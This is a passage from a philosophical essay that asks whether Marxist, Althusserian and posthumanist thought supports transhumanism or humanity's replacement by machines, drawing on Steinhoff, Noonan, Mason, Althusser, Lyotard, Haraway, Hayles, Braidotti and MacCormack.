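Steinhoff notes that Marxists often criticize what looks like a fixed condition of life by showing that a particular society produced it and that people can change it. Adam Smith, for example, explained the division of labour by a natural human propensity to barter, and Marxists answer that history produced the propensity. They criticize capital and religion in the same way. Steinhoff asks why they should not extend this criticism to natural limits. If capital and religion are barriers to human self-production, the process by which people make themselves into what they could be, then so are ageing and disease.

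Steinhoff connects Marxism with transhumanism through suffering, a word he uses in Marx's broad sense of 1844. He says his point is mainly about what kind of beings we are, not about ethics. Some suffering comes from class society and some from having a body. He thinks Marxists have mostly neglected the bodily kind, apart from a few forerunners such as Trotsky, Bogdanov and Bernal.

A more reluctant exception was the Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro, who thought that Marxists evade the subject of death in two ways. Some say that people under communism will feel so at one with society that they won't mind dying. Timpanaro replied that if changing people's attitude is an adequate answer to death, it should also be an adequate answer to exploitation. Others say that science will solve the problem once capitalism stops holding it back. He replied that medicine would improve but, short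 of "science fiction", people would still be frail and old age would still be unpleasant after the revolution.

The philosopher Kate Soper objected that nobody ever encounters nature in a pure form. Everyone dies, but death "comes in a thousand different ways", depending on the society. Steinhoff applies her point to the future. Marxists show that what seemed natural in the past was partly social, and he wants them also to expect that some of what seems natural today will turn out to be social. He calls this the "temporal inversion" of historical materialism.

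Death in childbirth illustrates the idea. In 1750, people could blame many such deaths only on nature. If a woman dies of one of the same complications today because her government closed the nearest hospital, we blame the government, since doctors could have treated her. People might one day be responsible for deaths from ageing in the same way. Steinhoff (2014), in *Transhumanism and Marxism*, had already suggested that once natural forces such as death prove unnecessary, they will continue only if humans decide that they should.

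This doesn't show that Marxism is inherently transhumanist. Even if the natural and the social are always mixed, society may not be able to dissolve the natural part. Every meal is a cultural product, but people still die if they stop eating. Capital and religion consist largely of what people do, so people could end them by acting differently, but cells would age under any system of property. Steinhoff partly allows for this when he describes natural sufferings as contingencies that people *might* overcome, and asks Marxists to investigate them. This weaker claim is persuasive, because Marxists have no good reason to declare in advance that ageing is off limits, and the line Timpanaro draws at science fiction shifts as science advances.

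Steinhoff also rejects Noonan's picture of transhumanists. Apart from Kurzweil and some religious groups, he says, they don't aim at perfection, and they expect posthuman life to bring new kinds of suffering that we may be unable to conceive. If he's right, posthumans would still have needs. Suppose the grandchild in the transformation case, who carries on as software, must share a limited supply of electricity with other uploaded people and can lose her friends. She would still be dependent, even though she no longer gets hungry. Noonan could still say that she is not human, since he thinks a human being must have a body, but he could not say that she had no basis for caring about anyone. Much of their disagreement depends on whether the needs that bind people together could survive the loss of the organic body, and neither argues that point at length.

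### From transformation to replacement

In his earlier paper, Steinhoff calls the human "the animal whose nature is to change its own nature". If that's right, the drugs, the edited genes and the brain scan in the transformation case are all expressions of human nature. But humans are changing *themselves* throughout that case, whereas in the replacement case something else takes their place.

Steinhoff's premises would support replacing humanity only if we added that the process of self-transformation matters and the beings who carry it on do not. Machines that kept remaking themselves would then continue what humanity had started, and the loss of humanity would not count against this outcome. Steinhoff comes closest to this view when he writes that the human is "but one stage in a process" that might last until the heat death of the universe. A successionist could cite that line, but Steinhoff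 wrote it while arguing that people should not have to accept death as inevitable, so he probably did not mean to endorse human extinction.

He also describes a transhumanist view in which forms of existence that now seem alien could bear "the mark of humanity". That doesn't supply the missing premise either, because for Marx people leave their mark on everything they produce, including things like bridges that are not their descendants.

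Even with the extra premise, replacement would have to meet Steinhoff's condition that "collective humanity" investigate its options and decide which to pursue. This rules out replacement initiated by one company. It is less clear what he would say if everyone voted for it. A vote to die out would be an act of self-determination, but it would also prevent any further ones. He quotes with approval Marx's description of a humanity in "the absolute movement of becoming", which suggests that the movement should continue, carried on by human beings.

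### Who could forbid it?

Davydov, a political scientist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, thinks Marxists are in a worse position than either Steinhoff or Noonan allows. He agrees with Steinhoff that Marx's premises lead towards transhumanism, and with Noonan that the result would be bad for people. For Marx, species-being is praxis, conscious activity that transforms the world and ourselves, and communism is a society of free creators. Engineers who build AI are doing what Marx said humans do, so Davydov asks who has the right to forbid them. But he argues that a powerful enough AI would make most people's creative work absurd, because nobody would have any use for something so unproductive.

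This argument passes over creative work too quickly. People sing in choirs even though much better recordings exist, and Marx valued free work as an expression of life, whether or not there was demand for it. But if machines already met every need, a choir could carry on as before, while a baker would lose the knowledge that somebody needed her work, which the two producers in Marx's notes on Mill enjoyed. Davydov, starting from production, arrives at much the same loss as Noonan.

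His question about who could forbid AI has at least a partial answer. Building a machine that could displace everyone is not a private form of self-expression, any more than making nerve gas in a shared kitchen is for a chemist who loves her subject. Steinhoff says that control over natural forces has to be social, and warns against leaving it to "a tiny corporate elite". Davydov is stronger on the practical problem of exercising that control. He criticizes the French theorist André Gorz for wanting technology to develop in harmony with human life without explaining who would judge what was harmonious. Davydov thinks only a world state could do this, and that Marxists may therefore have to give up the idea that the state will wither away.

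### Mason's defence of the human being

The British journalist Paul Mason proposes a humanist programme for keeping control of machines in *Clear Bright Future: A Radical Defence of the Human Being* (2019). In an extract published by Penguin (*Paul Mason: Governments are now controlling us through phone algorithms*), he writes that for 200 years automation has moved workers "to the side" of industrial processes, where they observe machines that have temporary and limited autonomy. He adds that humanity may step to the side permanently once machines can give themselves instructions.

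Mason then asks the reader to imagine handing every important decision to a machine that could run the country better than the government. He hopes the reader will scorn the idea. But he says millions of people have done roughly this with the market for three decades, and the habit may have prepared us to accept control by machines within the next hundred years. The comparison shows how people could reach the disempowerment case without a coup, and even regard it as common sense. It is inexact because a market depends on what people buy and sell, so they can still affect it by behaving differently. An AI system that ran the economy might not depend on them at all.

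He demands that people put intelligent machines under human control and programme them to achieve human values. Otherwise, he warns, their designers will build them around the values of Putin, Trump and Xi. In the Quietus interview *Popular Front 2.0*, he imagines asking a utilitarian AI how to run society and getting an aerosol of morphine in response. He says we have to start with a defence of the human being if we want to align a machine's expectations with ours.

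Mason bases that defence partly on species-being, according to *Paul Mason's Socialist Humanist Manifesto*, a review in the International Marxist-Humanist Organization's IMHO Journal. He lists traits he considers unique to humans, including language, constant learning, reason, and imagining things before making them. Like Byron's definition of human nature by what is unique to humans, the list is weak because AI agents already use language and plan what they build. Noonan's account of need is a better basis, and so is Mason's own ethic of helping people realize their full potential within a community, which doesn't require human abilities to be unique.

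The reviewer welcomes the book as "a real manifesto of socialist humanism" but wants more about what humans share with other animals. The reviewer also thinks Mason wrongly accuses Marx of neglecting gender and of uncritical productivism, or valuing output for its own sake. The charge of productivism matters for machine successors because, if Marx had valued output for its own sake, a more productive species of machine would have some claim to his approval. Noonan supports the reviewer, arguing that growth in productive power was never an end in itself for Marx.

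### Verdicts on the three cases

Noonan explicitly opposes replacement, at least where a superintelligence ignores people or wipes them out. He doesn't state a view on peaceful decline, but opposition to it follows closely from what he says about death. His contented old people can die without fear because they know that others will live well after them, whereas the last generation would know that nobody will. Steinhoff's view also has to be inferred. His argument doesn't support replacement in either form without the premise that the process matters more than the people. Mason's programme of human control implies that he would reject replacement too.

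They disagree most clearly about transformation. Noonan explicitly rejects it once it removes the organic needs that connect people. He could accept the woman's anti-ageing drugs if she were still willing to die eventually. He sets aside the ethics of genetic engineering, so he gives no verdict on her daughter's choice, but for him the grandchild who lives as software has gone too far. Steinhoff explicitly supports transformation, provided that humanity decides on it collectively. He would probably object that the family in the case is acting alone. In his earlier paper, he imagines giving much longer lives to both a poor Newfoundland fisherman and a chief executive, and points out that the fisherman would still depend on dwindling fisheries. Mason wants his readers to answer "no" when asked whether we are already post-human, but that leaves open what our descendants may become.

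Noonan, Mason and Steinhoff would all reject disempowerment. Noonan states that if socialists had freed human life from capital, it would "defeat the whole purpose" to hand health and life over to intelligent machines. Mason also states his opposition. Steinhoff's is inferred from his 2014 warning that technological progress may be the opposite of revolutionary if people lose their self-determination. They do not object to delegating work to machines, and Noonan expects a socialist society to keep deciding what machines may do. None of them explains how people would take a decision back from a system that had become much better than they were at making it.

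## Does rejecting humanism as a theory mean accepting human replacement?

Noonan, Steinhoff and Mason disagree about machines, but each starts from an account of what human beings are. Althusser (1964), in *Marxism and Humanism*, argued that Marxists should not start from such an account, and that Marx himself had stopped doing so in 1845. A reader who accepts this may wonder why a Marxist should object to machines replacing humanity if "man" explains nothing.

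### Humanism after Stalin

Althusser was responding to events in Moscow. Nikita Khrushchev condemned Stalin's "cult of personality" in 1956, and the Soviet authorities later announced that hostile classes had disappeared and that the state belonged to everyone, adopting the slogan "All for Man". Communists in the West took up the theme, which made it easier to talk to social democrats and Christians. According to Viewpoint Magazine's *Underground Currents*, Althusser thought the criticism of Stalin was necessary but considered it a disaster that the criticism came from the right, with humanism in theory and Soviet tanks in Budapest in practice. Platypus (2019) adds that he rejected the political hope behind the new humanism, that communists could win over the capitalist camp and make policy on behalf of all humanity.

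In the essay, which became the last chapter of *For Marx* (1965), Althusser objects that "cult of personality" describes how one man behaved but doesn't explain how a state came to be organized so that one man's psychology could have such consequences. He agrees that the terror should never have happened, but he doesn't think that calling it inhuman explains it.

### What Marx gave up in 1845

Althusser divides the young Marx's humanism into two periods. Until 1842, Marx thought like an Enlightenment liberal. He held that freedom is the essence of man, as weight is the essence of bodies, and that a free press could remind the state to be rational. Then the new Prussian king, from whom young radicals had expected reform, proved to be a despot, and Marx turned to Feuerbach. He now saw history as the story of a human essence that people lose in money, religion and the state, and will recover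 through revolution. The 1844 manuscripts belong to this second period.

On Althusser's reading, Marx dropped the whole story in 1845, including its assumptions that there is a universal human essence and that every individual carries it. He replaced them with new concepts, such as the forces of production and the relations of production (roughly, who owns and controls what people produce with). Suppose a mill owner in 1830 makes children work fourteen hours a day. A humanist might explain this by his greed, or by his alienation from his true nature. Althusser would point to competition, which puts pressure on any owner, whatever his character. An owner who sends the children home at noon will lose his customers to one who doesn't, and will soon lose the mill.

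Althusser later expressed this idea by calling history a process without a subject. People act in history, but *Reading Capital*, quoted in *Marx's theatre of economic categories* (2021), criticizes the assumption that they also wrote its script. On this view, neither the mill owner nor "humanity" wrote the part he plays.

Althusser thinks that Marx's sixth thesis, taken literally as a definition of man, "means nothing at all". He reads it as a signpost that directs us to study society, and he thinks that once we do, we no longer need the concept of man. This differs from the view Geras attacked, that people are nothing but their social relations. But Geras's evidence that Marx kept explaining things by human needs is still a problem for Althusser. Even the example of the mill depends on such needs, because the children would not go there if they did not have to eat. Althusser is more convincing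 if he claims only that human nature cannot explain why one form of society differs from another.

### A slogan worth keeping

Theoretical antihumanism rejects "man" only as an explanation. It does not deny that human beings exist, act or suffer, and its purpose is to understand them. Althusser says that nobody can know anything about men until the philosophical "myth of man is reduced to ashes".

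He doesn't want to abolish humanism in practice either. He considers it an ideology, meaning a system of images and ideas through which people live their relation to the world. Knowing that an idea is ideological doesn't make it go away, just as knowing the distance to the sun doesn't make the sun look far off. He thinks even a communist society would need ideology to help people adapt to changing conditions. A humanist slogan can bring allies together and draw attention to real problems. Marxists may therefore support or oppose it, depending on the circumstances, so long as they don't mistake it for an explanation.

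### From a useless concept to a worthless species

Séve brings out what is tempting about the inference from antihumanism to indifference when he restates the antihumanist view before disputing it. On that view, "man" is no more a real concept than "soul" is, and man's full development has as little future as the soul's salvation. If there are no souls, nobody needs to worry about losing one. Should we stop worrying about people too? Written out, the argument would be:

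1. Man explains nothing in history.
2. Whatever explains nothing in history has no value.
3. Losing something that has no value is no loss.
4. Therefore, man's disappearance would be no loss.

In the argument from rejecting humanism to accepting human replacement, "man" first means a concept in a theory and then several billion people. Psychiatrists stopped diagnosing hysteria because they came to think the concept explained very little, but the women who had received the diagnosis were real.

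The argument also depends on the implausible claim that only what explains history has value. Successionists in particular should not accept this claim, because if social relations explain history, an individual machine explains no more than an individual person does, and losing the machine would matter as little as losing the person.

A better argument starts from Althusser's remark that ethics is essentially ideology. If so, no science of history can show that human extinction would be terrible, but it can't show that AI deserves to inherit the world either. Althusser also denies that science could ever replace ethics. His theory leaves open the question of what we should value.

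Readers make a similar mistake about Michel Foucault when they take the ending of *The Order of Things* (1966) as a prophecy of extinction. Foucault imagines there that man might be erased, like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. By "man" he means a way of organizing knowledge, in which the human being is both what biology, economics and the study of language investigate and the knower who makes the investigation possible. He cannot mean the species, because he says that man is a recent invention, less than two centuries old. People would still exist if scholars gave up this way of thinking, so Foucault's image does not imply a verdict on human replacement.

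### Thompson's reply

The English historian E. P. Thompson, who had left the Communist Party in 1956, thought Althusser's theory was dangerous. In his essay "Socialist Humanism", quoted in *E.P. Thompson's break with Stalinism* (2024), he describes the revolt against Stalinism as partly "a revolt against inhumanity", meaning bureaucratic and twisted attitudes towards human beings. Thompson saw humanism as the point of the revolt and would not have accepted that it was only a useful slogan.

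E. P. Thompson attacked Althusser at length in *The Poverty of Theory* (1978). Contretemps' *Marxismes, de la science à l'expérience* explains that he saw an assault on history, on empirical research and on Man, whom Althusser had reduced to a bourgeois fiction, and that he responded with the concepts of experience and agency. Generation Online's *The poverty of criticism* summarizes his charge that Althusser has no categories for handling experience and no theory of change or class. A weaver whose wages fall runs short of money, compares notes with her neighbours, decides that her employer is cheating them, and perhaps joins a union. A theory that describes only her move from one position in a structure to another leaves all this out, and with it the person who objects to how she is treated. *The Althusserian Cul-de-Sac* later makes a similar complaint, that Althusser leaves the subjugated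 almost no possibility of critique, resistance or revolt.

This reply combines two charges, that Althusser cannot explain resistance and that he cannot justify it. The first charge has some force. Althusser writes that ideology acts on people "via a process that escapes them", and it is hard to see how anyone under its influence would come to reject it. He later answered that factories teach workers a discipline they can turn against their employers. But this explains how the weavers can act together, not why they think they have been wronged.

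The charge about justification is weaker. Althusser, like a historian who explains a famine by property law, can object to cruelty for the same reasons as anyone else, although he cannot derive the objection from his science.

One remark in Althusser's essay does show what worried Thompson. Althusser says that the "errors" of the Stalin period affected the superstructure, meaning the state and ideology, and that the socialist economic base was able to develop "without essential damage". Millions of people had died. Theoretical antihumanism did not oblige him to write this, but it is an easier thing to write if your theory keeps track of relations and not of people. A future Althusserian could describe human extinction in the same way, as a change of personnel that left production intact. (*E.P. Thompson’s break with Stalinism* finds that Thompson's own essay concentrated on dogmatism too,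 without a sustained critique of Stalin's crimes.)

In *Humanism and Anti-Humanism* (1986), Kate Soper complains that antihumanists keep relying on the humanist values they claim to reject. Althusser's essay is an example. Near the beginning, he says that the aim of revolutionary struggle has always been the end of exploitation "and hence the liberation of man". Without that aim, it would be unclear why a Marxist should want a revolution. So Thompson is right that socialists need a concern for human beings, but Althusser has one too, and it comes from the humanism he regards as ideology.

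### Mercer against humanists and posthumanists

An essay in *Public Seminar* (2016) remarked that there was still no useful Althusserian response to the Anthropocene, the proposed name for the period in which human activity has altered the whole planet. Mercer (2024) tries to develop one in *Ecology, Politics and the Crisis of Marxism*, published in *Rethinking Marxism*. He is replying to two Marxist humanists, Sunyoung Ahn and Matthew Flisfeder, who argue that posthumanists (the school of Haraway and Braidotti) have removed the human subject from the centre of theory and so left it with nothing to drive political action. Ahn and Flisfeder want a theory that calls on human beings to act. In a related essay, Flisfeder (2022) proposes a "dialectical humanism" that does not simply celebrate Man, since it accepts that the human subject is always divided from itself.

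Mercer agrees that posthumanism is apolitical, but argues that this fault comes from an ideological structure it shares with humanism, so returning to humanism will reproduce the fault. One plausible interpretation is that both sides make the standing of "the human" the main question. Humanists tell Man to take responsibility, and posthumanists tell him to be more modest. Neither piece of advice helps anyone decide whom to organize, or against whom, when a coal company, the banks that lend to it and the miners whose town depends on it have different interests.

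Mercer's alternative is a theoretical antihumanism rebuilt on a "political anthropology" drawn from Spinoza and Marx, though he says he only gestures towards it. An anthropology is an account of human beings, so even a defender of Althusser seems to need such an account. This supports the more modest version of antihumanism.

### Thinking after the sun

Althusser never discussed machines that might outlast us, but Jean-François Lyotard did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard*, he joined the revolutionary group Socialisme ou Barbarie in 1954 and was a political militant for the next fifteen years. In *The Inhuman* (Lyotard 1991, first published in French in 1988), he treats the politics inherited from the revolutionaries as redundant. He was not a follower of Althusser. He objects that humanists treat the value of man as something nobody may question.

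The first chapter, "Can Thought go on without a Body?", is a dialogue between speakers called HE and SHE. HE tells a group of philosophers that the sun will explode in 4.5 billion years, and that this is the only serious question facing humanity. When a person dies, others survive to think about the death, but nobody will be left to know that the sun has died. In *The End of Time*, Woodward contrasts Lyotard with phenomenologists, who start from lived experience and point out that even an astronomer, at home in the evening, sees the sun go down. HE would answer that lived experience depends on the earth and will end with it.

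HE thinks we can either ignore the problem or try to make thought independent of life on earth. He compares the body to hardware and language to software, and wants new hardware that could run on energy found anywhere in the cosmos. "Without a body" means without a human body, since thought would still need a machine. He claims that all technical research is really about finding such hardware, even if the researchers believe they are working on health or communications.

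He also presents the best objection to his own plan, from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The computers of the time followed binary logic, whereas people think by analogy, tolerate ambiguity, and can tell what is important without checking everything. HE concludes that engineers should take the body as their model.

SHE agrees that this would be an improvement but asks for much more. When you look at a jug, you see one side, know there are others, and never finish seeing it. SHE argues that a thinking machine would have to be among its data as the eye is in its field of vision. It would also have to suffer, as a writer does when she has to let go of an almost adequate sentence and wait, without knowing whether a better one will come. According to SHE, what we have not yet thought hurts because we are comfortable with what we have already thought. A machine that nothing made uncomfortable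 would have no reason to start thinking, so SHE says we need "machines that suffer from the burden of their memory".

Her last condition concerns sexual difference, which SHE takes as the model for an incompleteness of minds as well as bodies. Each sex finds something of the other in itself, but as a lack that it cannot grasp and that more information would not fill. People experience this lack as desire, which SHE thinks keeps thought going. The machines must therefore carry "the irremediable differend of gender" with them. (A differend, for Lyotard, is a conflict that no shared rule can settle.) Otherwise, SHE says, the pilot of the spaceship will still be entropy, the tendency of isolated systems to run down.

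Some of this has dated. HE calls the thinking machines of his day "weaklings" beside an untrained human brain, but today's language models learn from examples and cope well with ambiguity. SHE's question about suffering is harder to dismiss, since a machine could handle an ambiguous sentence without being troubled by it. But she doesn't show that all thinking requires suffering, and children often solve puzzles for fun. If any of OpenAI's new mathematical proofs are correct, a machine found them, apparently without suffering from the lack of them. SHE could reply that this isn't real thinking, but then she would be making suffering part of the definition of thought. Sexual difference is the weakest of her conditions. She admits that she doesn't know how fundamental it is, and hunger or the fear of death could also make a being feel incomplete.

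Still, her argument is close to Marx's in 1844, when he derived passion from need. In her view, people think because they lack things, much as Noonan believes they care for one another because they need things. So humanists aren't the only ones who claim that a being without needs would be missing something essential.

The sun's eventual death is a poor reason to replace humans. Even if thought ought to survive it, we have 4.5 billion years to prepare, and humans wouldn't have to die out before the machines left Earth. HE says that everything is "dead already" if thought ends with the sun. By the same reasoning, if the universe eventually runs down, the machines' thought is dead already too.

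Neither speaker simply represents Lyotard, who gives his own view in the book's introduction. He describes a process called "development", in which systems become more complex and spread without aiming at anything like human freedom. Its only limit is the death of the sun, and human interests come second to the survival of complexity. Lyotard says he does not adopt this hypothesis as his own, and calls development the ideology of the present. He asks what politics could still be except resistance to it. He thinks people can resist by drawing on what remains of childhood in them, the unformed state that education never completely replaces and from which art and criticism come. He calls this state inhuman too, but warns against confusing it with the inhumanity of the system.

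So although Lyotard refuses to take the value of man for granted, he explicitly calls for resistance to a process that would sacrifice human interests to complexity. He was discussing a tendency in his own society, so this is not quite a stated verdict on replacement. *Lyotard’s Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* similarly interprets his later version of the solar story as a plea to people now to stay alert to the erosion of humanity.

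### How an Althusserian would judge the three cases

The conclusions in this part are all inferences. Theoretical antihumanism is a bigger problem for successionists than for their opponents. Describing AI as the next step in cosmic evolution gives history a direction and a leading character. It replaces Man with Intelligence but keeps the rest of the humanist account of history. If history has no author, as theoretical antihumanism holds, then humans do not have that role and cannot pass it on to machines.

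Althusser would also distrust the claim that "humanity" must keep control of its future, because humanity as a whole has never controlled it. He could still support the slogan if it brought people together against a dangerous project, as long as they then asked who owned the machines and who gained from them. He could also accept that an AI company sincerely believed it was working for all humanity, since he thought the eighteenth-century bourgeoisie had to believe its own myth of universal freedom before it could convince anyone else.

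In the replacement case, an Althusserian would ask which social relations the machines reproduce. If software-run firms went on competing with one another after the last human being had died, capitalist relations would survive, with machines in the positions people once held. If the machines shared everything instead, Althusser's theory of history alone would give no grounds for objecting, but his political aim would, because exploitation would have ended without liberating any of the people who had suffered it. He would therefore probably reject replacement, whether violent or peaceful, but not because of his antihumanism.

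He would not object in principle to the transformation case, since he recognizes no human essence that the family could betray. He says that a socialist society must ceaselessly transform people, though he means their attitudes and behaviour, not their genes. He would ask who could afford the drugs and who owned the computer running the grandchild. If a company could switch her off for not paying her bill, she would depend on its owners more than any tenant depends on a landlord.

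He would find disempowerment the hardest case to describe in the usual terms. He writes that Marx's science allows people to master the events of history through their own practice, so he would have a reason to oppose a system that took this possibility away. But he would first ask which people had any power to lose. A cleaner who never had a say in how her firm was run might notice little difference when an AI system replaced the managers. But if the new system no longer needed her work, she could no longer threaten to strike, and that would matter a great deal to her.

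## Do posthumanist thinkers want humanity to give way to machines?

Althusser dropped "man" from the explanation of history but did not question the moral standing of human beings. Critical posthumanists do question it, denying that "Man" ranks above other living beings and machines. A successionist might therefore expect their support, reasoning that if people do not rank above machines, no one should mind when machines take over.

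Critical posthumanists mainly use "posthumanism" to mean a discourse that comes after human*ism*, as the cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter (2026) points out in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*. The word can lead readers to expect that these thinkers want humanity to give way to machines, but a person can give up humanism without wanting humanity to end.

### Who counts as "Man"?

Braidotti (2013) opens *The Posthuman* by remarking that not everyone can be sure of having always been human. By "human" she means the human of Enlightenment philosophy and law, a reasoning citizen who owns property and holds rights. An English wife in 1800 belonged to the species, but the law gave her husband control of most of what she owned. An enslaved woman in Jamaica was herself somebody's property. Animals and machines were further still from the ideal, and an essay in *Monthly Review* recalls that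 Descartes defined animals as mere machines.

In a later essay, Braidotti (2019) distinguishes two criticisms of this ideal and makes both. Post-humanism, as she uses the term, criticizes "Man" as the supposedly universal measure of all things, and post-anthropocentrism criticizes the ranking of one species above the rest. Giving the wife and the enslaved woman full rights would answer much of the first criticism, but it would do nothing for a pig or a computer. Only the second criticism bears directly on machine successors.

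### Haraway's cyborg

Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist with a doctorate in biology, brought machines into the argument. *A Manifesto for Cyborgs* (Haraway, 1985) was an attempt to write "an ironic political myth faithful to feminism, socialism, and materialism". Most people read the version she republished in 1991 as *A Cyborg Manifesto*. A cyborg is a hybrid of machine and organism, and Haraway says that by the late twentieth century everybody was one. Biologists had found language, tool use and social life in other animals, computers had blurred the difference between things that are designed and things that develop by themselves, and new machines were so small that they hardly seemed physical.

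Her cyborgs are therefore people who already exist. Some are village women in South-East Asia who assemble electronics for Japanese and American firms, and others are office workers whose jobs computers are changing. Haraway wanted these women to be able to act together. Socialist feminists had looked for something all women shared, such as a kind of labour, and she thought this had left out women who did not fit, above all women of colour. She blamed this partly on "Marxian humanism" and its Western idea of the self. Her alternative, which xenofeminists later drew on, was "affinity", an alliance that people choose without claiming to be the same. Her example was the Livermore Action Group, an anti-nuclear group in California whose members included engineers, witches, Christians and Leninists.

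This breaks with the Marx of 1844, for whom communism returns to people what alienation has taken. Haraway's cyborg was never whole, so it has no earlier state to return to, and she lists "unalienated labour" among the false promises of wholeness. She can still object that women in the electronics factory are insecure, badly paid and easy to fire, because that objection doesn't require a theory of lost human nature.

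A successionist could find lines to quote in the manifesto, such as "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert." But Haraway also dreads one kind of cyborg, which she calls the "awful apocalyptic telos", or end point, of Western domination: "an ultimate self untied at last from all dependency, a man in space". A superintelligence that left its makers behind and spread to the stars would fit this description better than anything that existed in 1985. She also mocks a high-tech imagination that can contemplate the destruction of the planet and a science-fiction escape from the consequences.

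### Hayles on minds without bodies

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles traces the history of the idea that a mind could leave its body behind. She starts with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with players in another room. If the judge cannot tell the machine from the human being by the text alone, Turing concludes that machines can think. Researchers who took up his challenge drew on the work of Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener, who had already defined information as separate from whatever carries it. Nearly four decades after Turing, the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed that a person is essentially a pattern of information that could be transferred from the brain to a computer.

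Hayles says that it was a small step from Shannon's definition of information to imagining information as a bodiless fluid that loses nothing when it changes containers. The definition suits telephone engineers, who have to transmit messages regardless of their meaning. But it doesn't follow that a person can be transmitted in the same way, any more than a cake can be sent to a phone because its recipe can.

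She herself holds that thinking takes its particular form from the body that does it, and she uses Turing's life as an example. A court convicted him over his homosexuality and ordered hormone treatment, and no skill with words could protect him from what the state did to his body.

Hayles doesn't want to go back to the old idea of the human. Weiss, in *Posthuman Pleasures*, quotes her as saying that posthumanity is already here and that the question is "what kind of posthumans we will be". Her nightmare, she writes in *How We Became Posthuman*, is a culture of posthumans who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories". She hopes for one that "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being" and knows that it depends on the material world to survive. Weiss also reports Hayles's charge that Moravec's idea of a bodiless mind revives the worst of the liberal humanist subject.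 Descartes had described a mind that merely has a body, and Moravec proposes to actually separate the two. On this view, people who want to upload themselves are still humanists of the kind that Hayles wants to leave behind.

She does once call intelligent machines humanity's "evolutionary successors", in a question about why Turing put a man and a woman into his game. But she argues throughout the book against the view of intelligence that makes such a succession seem natural.

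Hayles's argument about embodiment counts against successionists who say that what matters about us is a pattern, and that the pattern will live on in silicon. It does not prove that machines cannot think. An AI system runs on chips in a building that uses water and electricity, so it has a body of sorts. Hayles accepts this, saying in a remark quoted by Uzwyshyn that artificial cognizers "all have bodies", though radically different ones from ours. A successionist who expects machines to have minds of their own, better than ours, can therefore agree with her about bodies and remain a successionist.

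### "Humanity is overrated"

Braidotti briefly dismisses transhumanism as one of the "fuzzier new age visions" in popular debate. She takes more care to distance herself from people who hate humanity. In 2007 an eighteen-year-old shot eight people dead at a school near Helsinki, after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt with the words "Humanity is overrated". Braidotti concedes that humanity may well be overrated but warns against confusing philosophical antihumanism with misanthropy. She adds that with the human population approaching eight billion, any talk of extinction "seems downright silly".

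That is a bad argument, since passenger pigeons also numbered in the billions and were gone by 1914. She goes on to ask whether humanity has a future, so she may not have meant it as an argument. Her examples of what technology does under capitalism are better evidence of where she stands. Farmers in Britain fed meat to cows, which caused mad cow disease, at a time when people in Afghanistan were eating grass. The United States paid a subsidy of $1,057 for each cow, while the average yearly income in Ethiopia was $120. The line between humans and animals had blurred, but neither had benefited. She calls this a "perverse form of the posthuman", which shows that posthumanists don't all welcome every broken boundary.

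### A new humanism instead

Anticolonial writers knew more than most about what Europeans had done in the name of "Man", and several of them drew a different conclusion. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined Algeria's fight for independence, ended *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) by urging his readers to leave behind a Europe that talks of Man and kills human beings wherever it meets them, and to create a new humanity. Monthly Review groups him with W. E. B. Du Bois and Aimé Césaire, who also called for a "new humanism", and sees Marx's influence in all three. The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter developed the idea in a 2003 essay. She argues that one culture's picture of the human being, the Western and middle-class one she calls "Man", is treated as if it described all humans, and she wants to free the human from it.

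Fanon and Wynter treat humanism much like a medical textbook that describes the symptoms of a heart attack only as they appear in men, leading doctors to miss heart attacks in women. The textbook needs correcting, but its failure is no reason for medicine to care less about patients. Braidotti (2020) recognizes this difference between correcting humanism and rejecting it when she says that postcolonial and race theorists held Europeans to account without fully rejecting humanism's basic premises.

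Neither Fanon nor Wynter gave a verdict on machine successors, but it is fairly easy to infer that both would oppose them, because replacement would end humanity before most people had ever been full members of it. Wynter's argument also gives reason to doubt that a few researchers and entrepreneurs speak for everyone when they announce that "humanity" should make way. They are an unusual group, and the rest of the species has not appointed them. A posthumanist would object that the new humanism still leaves animals at the bottom. That is true, but for Fanon at least it wasn't the most urgent problem.

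### MacCormack's case for extinction

In *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020), the posthumanist philosopher Patricia MacCormack argues that people should stop having children and let the species die out so that other living things can flourish. She doesn't call for violence, and her aim isn't to make way for machines.

The critic Adam Kirsch draws a distinction that helps place her. In The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*, he separates Anthropocene antihumanism, which grows out of revulsion at the human destruction of nature, from transhumanism, a term he uses broadly enough to include people who look forward to being replaced by AI. Both camps imagine "worlds from which we have disappeared, and rightfully so". But Kirsch's antihumanists think the universe can have meaning without minds, whereas his transhumanists think it needs minds, though not human ones.

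MacCormack clearly belongs with the antihumanists. She recommends roughly the human extinction described in the peaceful replacement case. But if data centres and mines spread over the land that people had left, animals and forests would be under the control of machines instead of people. This suggests that she would welcome the extinction but reject the machine successor.

MacCormack's proposal treats everyone alike, though people do different amounts of harm. A farmer in Ethiopia has much less to answer for than the board of an oil company. It would also be strange to attempt voluntarily, since the people who cared most about animals would stop having children first, and the next generation would come from everyone else. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, The New Atlantis' review of Kirsch's book, adds that not all of his antihumanists hope for literal extinction. Some hope for, or merely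 expect, the collapse of the present civilization.

### Who is left to act?

Sunyoung Ahn, one of the two humanists Mercer was answering, argues in *Humanism Contra Post-humanism* (2023) that posthumanists' own theory led them away from politics. In her account, they blame humanists for inventing a domineering human subject and respond by redefining human beings as passive, finite and vulnerable. She turns to Marxist and socialist humanism to recover the idea of humans as agents of history, because she thinks only human action can bring about a better world for humans and nonhumans.

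The complaint is serious when applied to AI. Suppose a company is about to train a system that might displace everyone. A theorist could truthfully explain that the outcome depends on a network of chips, cables, investors and engineers, but this wouldn't help protesters outside the company work out whom to stop.

In *Animal Matters and Sublime Pets*, Tumino (2024) makes the harsher accusation that posthumanists hide class and, by celebrating hybrids of humans and other species, serve the biotechnology firms that profit from such hybrids. But an idea can be convenient for a company and still be correct. The accusation is also unfair to Haraway's manifesto, in which she wrote about wages, job losses and the welfare state, and wanted feminists to give high priority to a union for office workers.

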